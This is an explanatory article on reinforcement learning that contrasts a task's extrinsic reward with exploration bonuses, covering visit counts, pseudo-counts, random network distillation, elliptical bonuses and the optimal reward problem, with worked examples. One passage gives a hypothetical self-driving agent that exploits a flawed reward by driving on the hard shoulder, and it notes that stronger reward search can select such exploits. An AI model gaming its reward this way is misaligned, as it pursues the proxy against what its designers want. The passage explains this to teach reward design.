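# Exploration reward and extrinsic reward: why intrinsic rewards change during learning and are free for the designer to choose

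## What is an exploration bonus, and how does it differ from the task's own reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that bring more reward in the long run. In a video game the reward might be the change in the score, and for a walking robot its forward speed. Researchers call this kind of reward extrinsic. It comes with the task and defines success at it. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the designer adds to encourage the agent to try things it has not tried before. The agent learns from both rewards together.

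### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a rule that gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

An agent moves through a maze with three junctions in a row, each with a left door and a right door. At every junction, one door leads onward and the other sends the agent back outside, which ends the attempt (an episode). The correct door at the third junction leads to the exit, which gives a reward of 1, the only reward in the maze. The junctions are the states and the doors are the actions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always go left". It may involve chance, as in "toss a coin at every junction".

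The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that picks three correct doors collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return from the first junction is 0.81. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the expected return from a state, or from taking an action in a state. For the best policy, the correct values of the three junctions are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For the coin-tossing policy, they are about 0.10, 0.23 and 0.5, because half of the attempts that reach each junction fail there. The agent doesn't know these values at the start and has to estimate them from the rewards it receives. Many algorithms then favour states or actions with higher estimates.

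### Why random action fails when rewards are sparse

Choosing doors by coin toss gets the agent through the three-junction maze once in eight attempts on average. With twenty junctions there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of doors and only one works, so the chance falls to about one in a million. Until the first success, every attempt returns zero, even one that passed nineteen correct doors, so all the value estimates stay at zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called a sparse reward.

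Theorists call the maze a "combination lock". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) argues that a learner which does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess every correct action at once. A similar problem, Deep Sea, appears in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small test problems. The agent crosses an N by N grid, the action that moves it right differs from cell to cell, and a random policy reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode. The version in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) is harder because each move to the right carries a small penalty, so the one successful route returns 0.99 and every other route returns zero or less. Until the agent finds the reward, all its experience favours moving left.

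The lock is still easy to open for an agent that keeps track of what it has tried. According to *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), an agent acting at random needs 2ᴺ episodes on average to reach the chest at the end of Deep Sea. An agent that moves right wherever it already knows how, and guesses only in cells that are new to it, needs an average of (N + 1)/2. For N = 20, that is 10.5 episodes instead of about a million. There are only two actions, so a wrong guess reveals the right one, and the agent never has to guess in that cell again.

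Larger tasks have the same structure. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). Learning algorithms often do not find a single positive reward in games of this type. A designer could write a denser reward by hand, such as one for every door, but Burda and colleagues note that doing this for every task is often impractical.

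### The sum of two rewards

The alternative is to leave the task's reward alone and add a general-purpose one to it. At each step the agent learns from

r = e + βi

where e is the extrinsic reward, i is the exploration bonus, and β is a weight that sets how much the bonus counts.

Suppose that in the twenty-junction maze, i is large at junctions the agent has rarely reached. About half of the early attempts reach the second junction and earn a bonus there, so the agent learns the first correct door. As the agent keeps visiting the second junction, the bonus there shrinks and becomes smaller than the bonus at the third. In the ideal case, the agent learns the route through twenty separate guesses between two doors, instead of having to guess one sequence out of a million. When it reaches the exit, it receives e and can learn from it.

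Papers write the sum in several ways. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses λi + (1 − λ)e, with λ between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, this is equivalent to e + βi with β = λ/(1 − λ), because dividing every reward by the positive constant 1 − λ does not change which policies are best. When λ = 1, the agent receives only the bonus.

Designers typically fix β in advance and tune it by hand, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, although the best balance may vary between tasks and stages of training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the weight to shrink over time, because a bonus that persists can leave the final policy suboptimal.

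Adding an exploration bonus to the task's own reward can help when that reward is sparse, but it doesn't always. The experiments in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) included a noisy combination lock with four actions per step. On the longer locks, the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) never collected any reward by itself, but with the bonus of Burda and colleagues it eventually did, after a large number of episodes. A different algorithm, a deep Q-network that replayed its most instructive stored experiences, also did well without a bonus. When the experimenters placed small rewards to lure agents towards dead ends, PPO failed even with the bonus. For Atari games, *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) cites a study in which such bonuses did not consistently beat simply acting at random a small part of the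 time.

### The main kinds of bonus

Designers have proposed many things for i to measure, and most belong to a few families. Yu and colleagues describe these families in their survey, as do Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) in their comparison, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* A count-based bonus is larger for states the agent has visited less often. A prediction-error bonus rewards observations that the agent's own predictive model gets wrong. An information-gain bonus depends on how far a new observation shifts the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. A state-entropy bonus rewards the agent for spreading its time widely over the possible states. An empowerment bonus rewards the agent for being in a position where its actions strongly influence what it will observe later.

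### Three differences between the rewards

The extrinsic reward and the bonus differ first in where they are calculated and what goes into the calculation. The environment supplies e, while the learning system computes i. In the maze, the agent's position is enough to calculate e, but a count-based bonus also requires the record of the agent's earlier visits. Other bonuses draw on the agent's internal model of the world (Latyshev and Panov, 2023, *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*). A person usually has to write the extrinsic reward as well as the bonus, so the difference is not in who writes them.

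The two rewards also differ in whether they stay fixed. The exit gives a reward of 1 on the first visit and on the thousandth. This reward is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the state and action. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes extrinsic reward as a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. A bonus for rarely visited junctions is non-stationary, because the same junction gives a smaller bonus later in training than it did at the start. Most exploration bonuses behave this way. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) explains why by writing the bonus as a function of the state, the action and a set of parameters, such as a table of visit counts, so that the bonus changes when the parameters change.

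The last difference is that only the extrinsic reward measures success. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) measure performance by the extrinsic reward the agent achieves, and use the intrinsic reward only to influence how the policy changes. An agent that visited all twenty junctions but never left the maze could collect a lot of bonus reward and would still have failed.

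Burda and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge using only the exploration bonus. The agent had no access to the game's score, which they used only to measure its performance. In one setting, four of five runs reached a best score of 6,700. The agent earned points because reaching new rooms involves actions that also score, such as taking the key that opens a door. It had no incentive to repeat those actions once they became familiar, so its scores were not consistently high.

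### Intrinsic reward, exploration bonus, reward shaping

"Intrinsic reward" is the broadest of the three terms, covering any reward that the learning system itself computes and either adds to the extrinsic reward or uses in its place. An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or information. Some intrinsic rewards serve other purposes. For example, *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a reward for minimising surprise, which can leave an agent staring at a wall in a safe environment. Zheng and colleagues use a neural network as the intrinsic reward, and their algorithm adjusts it during training to raise the extrinsic return, whether or not that involves anything new.

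Reward shaping usually means adding hints about the task, such as a reward for getting nearer to the goal or for keeping a football-playing robot close to the ball. Lidayan and colleagues formally define a shaping reward as one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, whereas an intrinsic reward may depend on the agent's entire history. When it does, the sum e + βi is generally no longer a valid reward for the original Markov decision process. Lidayan and colleagues call both shaping and intrinsic rewards "pseudo-rewards".

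The literature uses these terms much more loosely, so it is safer to check what a given reward depends on than to rely on its name. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* uses "intrinsic rewards" and "exploration bonuses" as synonyms. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats the intrinsic reward as a form of exploration bonus, while Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, treats the exploration bonus as a form of intrinsic reward. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* calls the plain sum of e and βi a "shaped reward".

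### The psychologists' distinction

Engineers borrowed the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from psychology, where they describe why a person does something. The standard reference is *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000). A pupil who does mathematics homework because it is interesting has an intrinsic motivation, and a classmate who does it for the grade has an extrinsic one. Evidence from animals helped lead psychologists to the idea. In a 1950 experiment that Barto recounts, rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles and learned to open them, even though they got no food or water for it.

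The engineers' version differs from this in at least two ways. First, an intrinsically motivated person does the activity for its own sake, whereas a designer normally adds a bonus because it may help the agent find extrinsic reward. Second, Ryan and Deci (2022) report in *Self-Determination Theory* that prizes, deadlines and close supervision tend to diminish a person's intrinsic motivation for an activity. In r = e + βi, however, a larger e does not change i for the same experience, and the learning algorithm receives only the total, r.

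Aubret and colleagues class hunger as an extrinsic motivation even though it arises within the body, so "intrinsic" does not simply mean "inside". Barto goes further and argues that all of an animal's reward signals originate inside it, since a pat on the head is not rewarding until the nervous system turns it into a signal. On this view, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only by degree, in how directly the rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success. Eating is near one end of this continuum, and play is a long way towards the other.

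## Who decides what the two rewards are?

The research literature treats the extrinsic reward as given and the bonus as free for the designer to choose, even though people usually write both. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) treat the "objective" reward as fixed by the problem description and let the designer choose the reward that the agent learns from.

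This is a fair description of chess or an Atari game, where the rules define a win or the game keeps score. Zheng and colleagues list tasks that it doesn't fit. A program that works with people may be meant to satisfy them, but satisfaction has no built-in score. An engineer may want a system to save energy, get through more work and respond faster, and must decide how to weigh these goals against each other before there is a single number to maximise.

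### Every reward signal comes from inside the machine

Barto's view that all reward signals arise inside the organism seems to conflict with the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which an arrow carries reward from the environment to the agent.

Barto argues that the agent box in the diagram stands only for the component that learns from reward, and that people misread it when they take it for a whole animal or robot. Everything else belongs to that component's environment, including the robot's sensors, its memory and the circuitry that turns events into reward signals. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, makes the same point about engineering practice. Robots rarely have an outside critic that sends them suitable rewards, so designers build one into the machine. Even a signal from outside, such as a person pressing a button marked "good", is only an input until the designer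 decides to count it as reward.

Barto rejects the idea that extrinsic rewards are those triggered by outside events and intrinsic rewards are those triggered by something inside the organism. Food comes from outside, but whether it is rewarding depends on the animal's hunger. Curiosity usually needs an outside object, such as the mechanical puzzles that monkeys worked at. Barto keeps the two terms because they are useful, but doubts that anyone can define them rigorously.

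### The optimal reward problem

It is more useful to ask what a reward is for than where it comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), took evolution as their model. Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, yet animals find food, play and exploration rewarding in themselves. For machines, Niekum asked whether some other reward function would let an agent learn a given problem faster than the original one does.

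Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a formal search, now known as the optimal reward problem. The designer starts with a measure of success, F, which gives a score to an agent's whole history of behaviour. The designer also has a set of candidate reward functions and a particular learning agent. For each candidate R, the designer lets the agent learn from R in a range of environments, records the history h that results, and scores it with F. The optimal reward is the candidate with the best average score:

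R* = arg max E[F(h)], over all candidates R

The agent never learns from F directly unless F is the reward it was given. If the candidates include a reward equal to F, the winner by definition scores at least as high as that reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether any other reward scores higher.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird lives in a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird cannot see the worm until the bird reaches its square. F is the number of worms eaten in a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

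The bird learns a model of its world by counting what followed each action, and at every step it follows the best plan according to that model. The model uses only the present observation, so the bird cannot take into account which corridors it has just searched.

The candidate rewards were weighted sums of two terms. The first used the measure of success itself as a reward, and was 1 when the bird had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. This term is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.5 if it was two and 0.9 if it was ten, so it rewards the bird for doing what it has not done lately. Singh and colleagues searched over the two weights and averaged the results over 200 simulated worlds.

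| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on not repeating recent actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird whose reward was the measure of success ate about one worm in its life. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random did far better because it kept moving. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on avoiding repetition as on eating, and it led the bird to sweep the corridors systematically. The weight on eating still had to be positive, because otherwise the bird would have had no reason to eat the worms it found.

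### Why the best reward depends on the agent's limits

The bird's reward made up for something the bird could not do. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalize this explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They argue that when an agent has some limit, such as too little planning, a poor memory or a wrong model, the designer gains by giving it a reward that differs from the measure of success. They also argue that the right reward depends on the limit.

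In their version of the worm experiment, an agent that could keep track of the corridors it had searched ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps. The forgetful bird with the best reward ate about 75, a random one ate 6, and the forgetful bird with the success-only reward ate almost none. The added reward made up for much of the missing memory, but not all.

A second experiment varied the limit directly. This time the bird could always see the worm, but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead. With a shorter horizon, it was sometimes too far from the worm for any of its plans to reach it, so all its options looked equally worthless. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth from zero to nine. At depth zero the reward made no difference, because a bird that does not plan acts at random. At depths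 between zero and eight, the extra reward for not repeating recent actions helped a great deal, and in some cases improved performance as much as at least two more steps of planning. From depth eight onwards, no reward did better than the plain measure of success. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward.

The best reward can even discourage what an exploration bonus normally encourages. In another grid, the agent's location sensor could not distinguish between two squares in a dark room in the middle. With the success-only reward, the agent kept walking into the room and out again on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other side. A prediction-error bonus would have rewarded the agent for entering the room. The best reward instead included a large penalty for entering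 places where the agent's model was persistently wrong, and a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. With this reward, the agent walked around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step instead of 0.014, almost as many as on the best route that avoids the room.

Sorg and colleagues built these grids to expose particular weaknesses, so the size of the gains doesn't show how large they would be on other tasks. They also tried the acrobot, an existing test problem in which a two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint and the agent has to swing its tip above a line. They measured how many steps the agent needed to do this 50 times. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped at every setting except the one where its representation of the arm was too coarse to use that information.

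These results also bear on whether a designer should insist on a bonus that leaves the best policies unchanged. Potential-based shaping, a restricted kind of added reward, has this property, but Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) prove in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that it covers only part of what a free choice of reward can achieve. The forgetful bird shows why a freer choice can matter. According to its own model, the policy that got it stuck was the best one under the success-only reward, so no reward that preserved that policy would have helped.

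### One reward with two jobs

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function has two jobs. It expresses what the designer prefers, and it drives the learning algorithm, where it is one more setting to tune, like the learning rate. Researchers call this double use the preferences-parameters confound. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call the two jobs evaluation and guidance. Sorg and colleagues call it "breaking the confound" when a designer uses one function to evaluate the agent and another to guide it.

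Another experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how different the jobs are. A simulated animal moves around a larger grid with a box in each of two corners. It can eat only in the moment after it opens a closed box, and F is the number of meals. Among rewards that depended only on whether the animal had just eaten, the best gave 0.7 after a meal and −0.005 at every other step. Giving 0 at those other steps would have made the same behaviour best, since subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which behaviour is best in a task with no end point. But the small penalty changes how the animal learns. Its value estimates start close to zero, so anything it has tried without success soon has a slightly lower estimate than anything it has not tried. The animal therefore tries new things, although the reward contains no term for novelty.

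When the candidate rewards could also depend on the state of the boxes, the winning reward encouraged the animal to open them. In one condition, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. The winning reward penalised the hungry animal by 0.05 on most steps but by only 0.01 when a box was half-open, so the animal had already learned to reach and open the boxes when food appeared. Some other candidates made animals open boxes even more often, but those animals did not take the time to eat. A designer who measured success by box-opening would have picked one of these worse rewards.

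The usual sum r = e + βi only partly separates evaluating the agent from guiding its learning. The bonus i just guides learning, but the extrinsic reward e does both, so its scale and sparseness still affect learning. In the worm experiment, where the designer could choose both weights, the best reward greatly reduced the weight on eating.

### Automating the search

Searching for a reward function can take far more computation than using one. In the boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions, simulating whole lifetimes for each. It may be better to let the agent use that much computation to plan more deeply.

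Bratman and colleagues addressed this objection. They distinguish between showing that a better reward exists and showing that it is worth the effort of finding it. In their design, an outer learner chooses reward functions and is rewarded by the designer's measure of success, while an inner agent acts on the reward the outer learner chooses. They gave this pair the same computing time per decision as a conventional agent that spent all of it on planning. The pair did better in several small worlds and in the board game Othello. The effort of finding a reward matters less when the designer will use it for a long time.

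The other way to reduce the computation is to improve one reward function gradually instead of testing every candidate, as *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* does. A planning agent uses a known procedure to choose actions from its reward function, so the method can calculate how a small change in each reward weight would alter the actions, and estimate from experience how that would alter the objective return. It then shifts the weights toward a higher return while the agent is running. It typically settles on a local optimum, which is a reward that no small change would improve but that may not be the best one overall.

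That method worked for agents that plan with a fixed procedure. Zheng and colleagues extended the idea in 2018 to agents that learn their policy from experience. Their algorithm repeats two updates. The first changes the policy's parameters, θ, to increase the sum of both rewards, giving new parameters θ′. The second changes the intrinsic reward's parameters, η, to increase the extrinsic return J alone. The link between them is the chain rule:

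∇η J = ∇θ′ J · ∇η θ′

The last factor measures how a change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the policy update, and the factor before it measures how a change in the policy affects the extrinsic return. The algorithm uses both to work out which intrinsic reward would have led to a higher extrinsic return.

Zheng and colleagues compared their learned intrinsic reward with learning from the game score alone on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The learned reward improved results on most games. They also compared it with a cruder intrinsic reward, a constant amount for every step the agent stays alive. The comparison with the score-only agent somewhat favours their method, because they tried six weights for the intrinsic reward and four values of another setting and plotted the best results, while the score-only agent kept its published settings.

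In this design, the reward and the policy are learned together in one run. A 2019 follow-up, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a reward function over many lifetimes, each starting with a new, untrained agent. The learned reward encouraged useful exploration early in a lifetime and could also train kinds of agents that were not used to develop it. A learned policy is harder to reuse because it specifies actions, which may not work for a different agent or in a changed environment.

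Researchers have since used language models to help design rewards. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot task and asked it for reward functions written as short programs. They trained an agent on each program, scored the agents with a separate measure of success, and gave the model a summary of the results so that it could write better programs. This is the optimal reward problem with a language model proposing the candidates. The resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. In *Motif*, from the same year, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of short text messages from the dungeon game NetHack and choose the one that described the better event. They turned those judgements into an intrinsic reward. An agent trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained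 directly on the score.

These systems automate the choice of the guiding reward, but they still need an external measure of success or a person's description of the task. The rewards a language model writes for other agents differ from the rewards it receives during its own training.

### People design the extrinsic reward too, and often badly

The scheme depends on F being right. Sorg states the assumption that the designer understands his or her own preferences and wants the best agent for them, and explains in the same work why this is often false. A designer building a self-driving car might penalise crashes and reward arrival, then find that the car drives along the hard shoulder because the reward doesn't penalise it. The designer then has to decide whether to add penalties for that, for speeding and for changing lanes too often. Designers often correct the first version of an extrinsic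 reward after seeing how an agent behaves with it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally distinguishes a true reward from a proxy reward. The true reward expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent does not know the true reward, so it optimises the proxy instead. The paper assumes that the true reward is in practice too complex to write down exactly. A designer can construct the proxy in many ways, for example by choosing between pairs of recorded behaviours and fitting a reward function to the choices.

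The designer judges the bonus by the extrinsic reward, but the extrinsic reward is itself only a stand-in for what the designer wants. Better reward search does not close the gap between the extrinsic reward and what the designer wants, and may widen it. If F ignores driving on the shoulder, the search will select whichever guiding reward produces the fastest arrivals, even if the car uses the shoulder to get there. A more thorough search will find such rewards more reliably.

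People choose both the extrinsic reward and the bonus, and a machine computes both. Within a given project, the extrinsic reward is the standard of success and the bonus is a means of reaching it. The claim that the extrinsic reward is given and the bonus is free therefore describes their roles, not their origins. The same formula can have either role. Sorg and colleagues added the height of the acrobot's tip as an aid to learning and judged the agent only by how quickly it finished. They note that an earlier paper on the same problem had, in effect, used a reward based on height as the objective.

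A designer can choose a bonus purely for its results. The designer can reward novelty without valuing it, penalise surprise, or let the bonus fade, and can drop any of these if the extrinsic return suffers. A designer may also have good reason to rewrite the extrinsic reward, as with the car on the shoulder, but doing so changes the task, so an agent's scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

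## Why does an exploration bonus change while the agent learns?

Things stop being new to an agent once it has encountered them often enough. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) argue in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that exploration bonuses are necessarily non-stationary, since "what is new and novel becomes old and boring with time".

In the notation of *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, the bonus is

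B(s, a | φ)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and φ is whatever record of past experience is used to calculate the bonus. The agent's steps keep changing φ, so the bonus changes too.

Bonuses differ mainly in what φ is. In the crudest version, φ is a list of the states the agent has visited, and the bonus is 1 for a state not on the list and 0 otherwise.

### Counting visits

More often, φ is a table of visit counts n(s), and the bonus is β/√n(s). With β = 1, the first visit to a state earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

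The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because the likely error in an average of n noisy samples shrinks at that rate, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates could still be. A bonus that shrinks faster can end exploration too soon. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/n can have the usual guarantee of near-optimal behaviour.

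In a small example, an agent chooses between two rooms at every step. Room A gives an extrinsic reward of 0.2 per visit, and room B gives none. Each visit also earns a count bonus of 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier visits to that room. The agent picks the room with the larger immediate sum of reward and bonus, without planning ahead.

| Choice | Earlier visits to A | Earlier visits to B | Total for A | Total for B | Agent goes to |
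|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | A |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.71 | A |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | B |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | A |

Going to B is right at the second choice and wrong at the third, although the rooms and their extrinsic rewards are the same. Only φ, here the pair of visit counts, has changed. An agent that could see the two doors but not the counts could not tell these two choices apart.

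The agent never visits B more than 24 times, because a 25th visit would earn 1/√25 = 0.2, and A always offers 0.2 plus some bonus. The last few visits to B are very far apart. The 24th comes only after almost 59,000 visits to A, because until then A's remaining bonus keeps its total reward higher than B's. If the bonus were 1/(n + 1) instead, the agent would visit B at most four times.

### Pseudo-counts

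In a video game, almost no screen repeats exactly, so the count for the current screen is nearly always zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens it has processed so far. They then used those probabilities to calculate a number that behaves like a count.

Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a screen now, and ρ′ the probability it would give after processing that screen once more. If the model were a plain table with N̂ sightings of this screen among n̂ in total, then

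ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

When one more sighting would hardly change the probability, the denominator is tiny and the pseudo-count is large, so the screen counts as familiar. Viteri and colleagues work through a case with four possible observations, where the model starts with a count of one for each. Suppose it has processed six observations, one of them a red light. It gives the red light a probability of 2/10, which would rise to 3/11 after another sighting, so the formula gives a pseudo-count of 2. In this model the pseudo-count is always the real count plus one, which gives exactly the bonus in the two-room example.

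For Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. The agent receives 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.05 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 1. Within 50 million frames, an agent with this bonus consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

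Another experiment tested whether pseudo-counts follow real counts. In the game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The experimenters made it wait for 250,000 frames, then walk for 250,000, then repeated both periods. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time the chicken got there, and it grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings, although it was only a fraction of that number. It also rose slightly during the second waiting period, when the chicken did not cross at all. The start and the far side look partly alike, so training the model on one changed its estimate for the other, which could not happen with a table of counts.

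In this design φ is the density model's parameters, and how the bonus falls depends on how the model learns. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the theory requires the model's learning rate to decay over time. Suppose instead that this rate stayed constant, so that after each observation the model moved every probability 1% of the way towards what it had just seen. For a screen that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience, the formula would give a pseudo-count of about 10, whether the agent had been playing for an hour or a year, so the bonus for that screen would level off above zero.

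### Random network distillation

Random network distillation is the method that Burda and colleagues used for their agents in Montezuma's Revenge. It needs no counts, only two neural networks. The target network has random weights, which nobody ever trains. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers, f(x), that have no particular meaning. The predictor network, with weights θ, learns to produce the same numbers from the screens that the agent encounters. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

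B = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error is small for familiar screens and large for unfamiliar ones. Here φ is θ, the predictor's weights.

Burda and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant, and measured the error on new images of the other digit. The error was smaller when the training data contained more images of that digit. Ordinary training did not generalise far enough for the predictors to copy the target perfectly on every input. A powerful enough learner could in principle do this, which would remove the bonus even for screens the agent had never seen.

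For years it was unclear what this error measures. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied infinitely wide networks in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. They proved that the expected squared error in this case equals, up to a constant factor, the disagreement among many separately initialised networks trained on the same data. Such networks agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Real networks have finite width, so the result is an approximation for them.

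The method does not control how quickly the bonus falls. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, compared the bonus with known visit frequencies on a small dataset. Before training, when every point was equally new, the bonus already varied between points. After training, it did not clearly separate points that were common in the data from rarer ones. Yang and colleagues were arguing for their own replacement method, which roughly halved the mismatch after training.

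The errors vary greatly in size during training, so Burda and colleagues divide them by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic return varies. That estimate is also part of φ, so the bonus for a screen can change even when the predictor's error on it has not.

### The elliptical bonus

*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) generalised counting in a different way. It gives the example of a household robot whose camera captures clocks, as well as trees moving outside the window. Counting is useless here because every image is unique and so has a count of one.

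Their method, E3B, first passes the observation through an encoder, ψ, which reduces it to a list of features. They train the encoder to keep whatever helps to work out which action led from one observation to the next, so it tends to discard the clocks and the trees. The bonus is

B = ψ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ ψ(s), where C = λI + Σ ψ(sᵢ)ψ(sᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier steps of the current episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant that ensures C has an inverse. C grows in the directions of earlier feature lists, so multiplying by its inverse makes the bonus small in those directions.

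Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the agent has had nine observations with the features (1, 0). C then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another observation of (1, 0) earns a bonus of 1/10, while (0, 1) still earns 1. An observation in between, such as (0.6, 0.8), earns 0.36/10 + 0.64/1 = 0.676. Observations with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse, which gives the method its name.

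If every state had its own feature, C would be a table of counts, and the bonus would be 1/(n + λ). This bonus falls at the faster rate that Kolter and Ng warn about in their proof. But their result applies to counts that accumulate over the agent's whole life, whereas E3B resets C at the start of every episode.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* treats C as the only part of this bonus that changes. But the published algorithm also trains the encoder after each episode, so φ includes the encoder's weights, and the same observation can have different features later.

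*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tests a version of the formula for training language models. This version takes its features from the model's final layer, sums C over past correct answers instead of over one episode, and takes the square root of the result. With one feature per state, it would again give 1/√(n + 1).

### History, training and resets

The agent's history changes φ in all of these designs. In a table of counts, history is the only cause of change, and its effect is exact. A fifth visit to a state lowers that state's bonus from 1/√4 to 1/√5 and leaves every other state's bonus unchanged. History can also raise a bonus. In the worm experiment, the bird's reward for an action grew with the time since it last took that action, so its reward for searching a corridor recovered between visits.

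The bonus also changes as an auxiliary network, such as a density model, a predictor or an encoder, is trained. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) designed a bonus that lets us distinguish the effect of this training from the effect of visits. On each visit to a state, the predictor's target is drawn at random from a distribution with a known mean and variance σ². After n visits, the best possible prediction is the average of the n targets, and its expected squared distance from the mean is σ²/n. The bonus is the squared distance between the actual predictor's output and the mean. It is at most the sum of σ²/n, which depends only on the visits, and a second term measuring how far the actual predictor is from the best possible one, which depends on how well the network has trained.

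A designer can remove some of the change that comes from training. In the *Large-Scale Study*, the bonus was the error in predicting the features of the next observation. It could change because the prediction model was learning or because the features were. Changes from the prediction model were unavoidable, but Burda and colleagues could remove those from the features by computing them with an untrained random network. Agents that learned from this bonus without the game score beat random play in 70% of the Atari games. Agents with learned features did so in 75%, so changing features did no obvious harm in these games.

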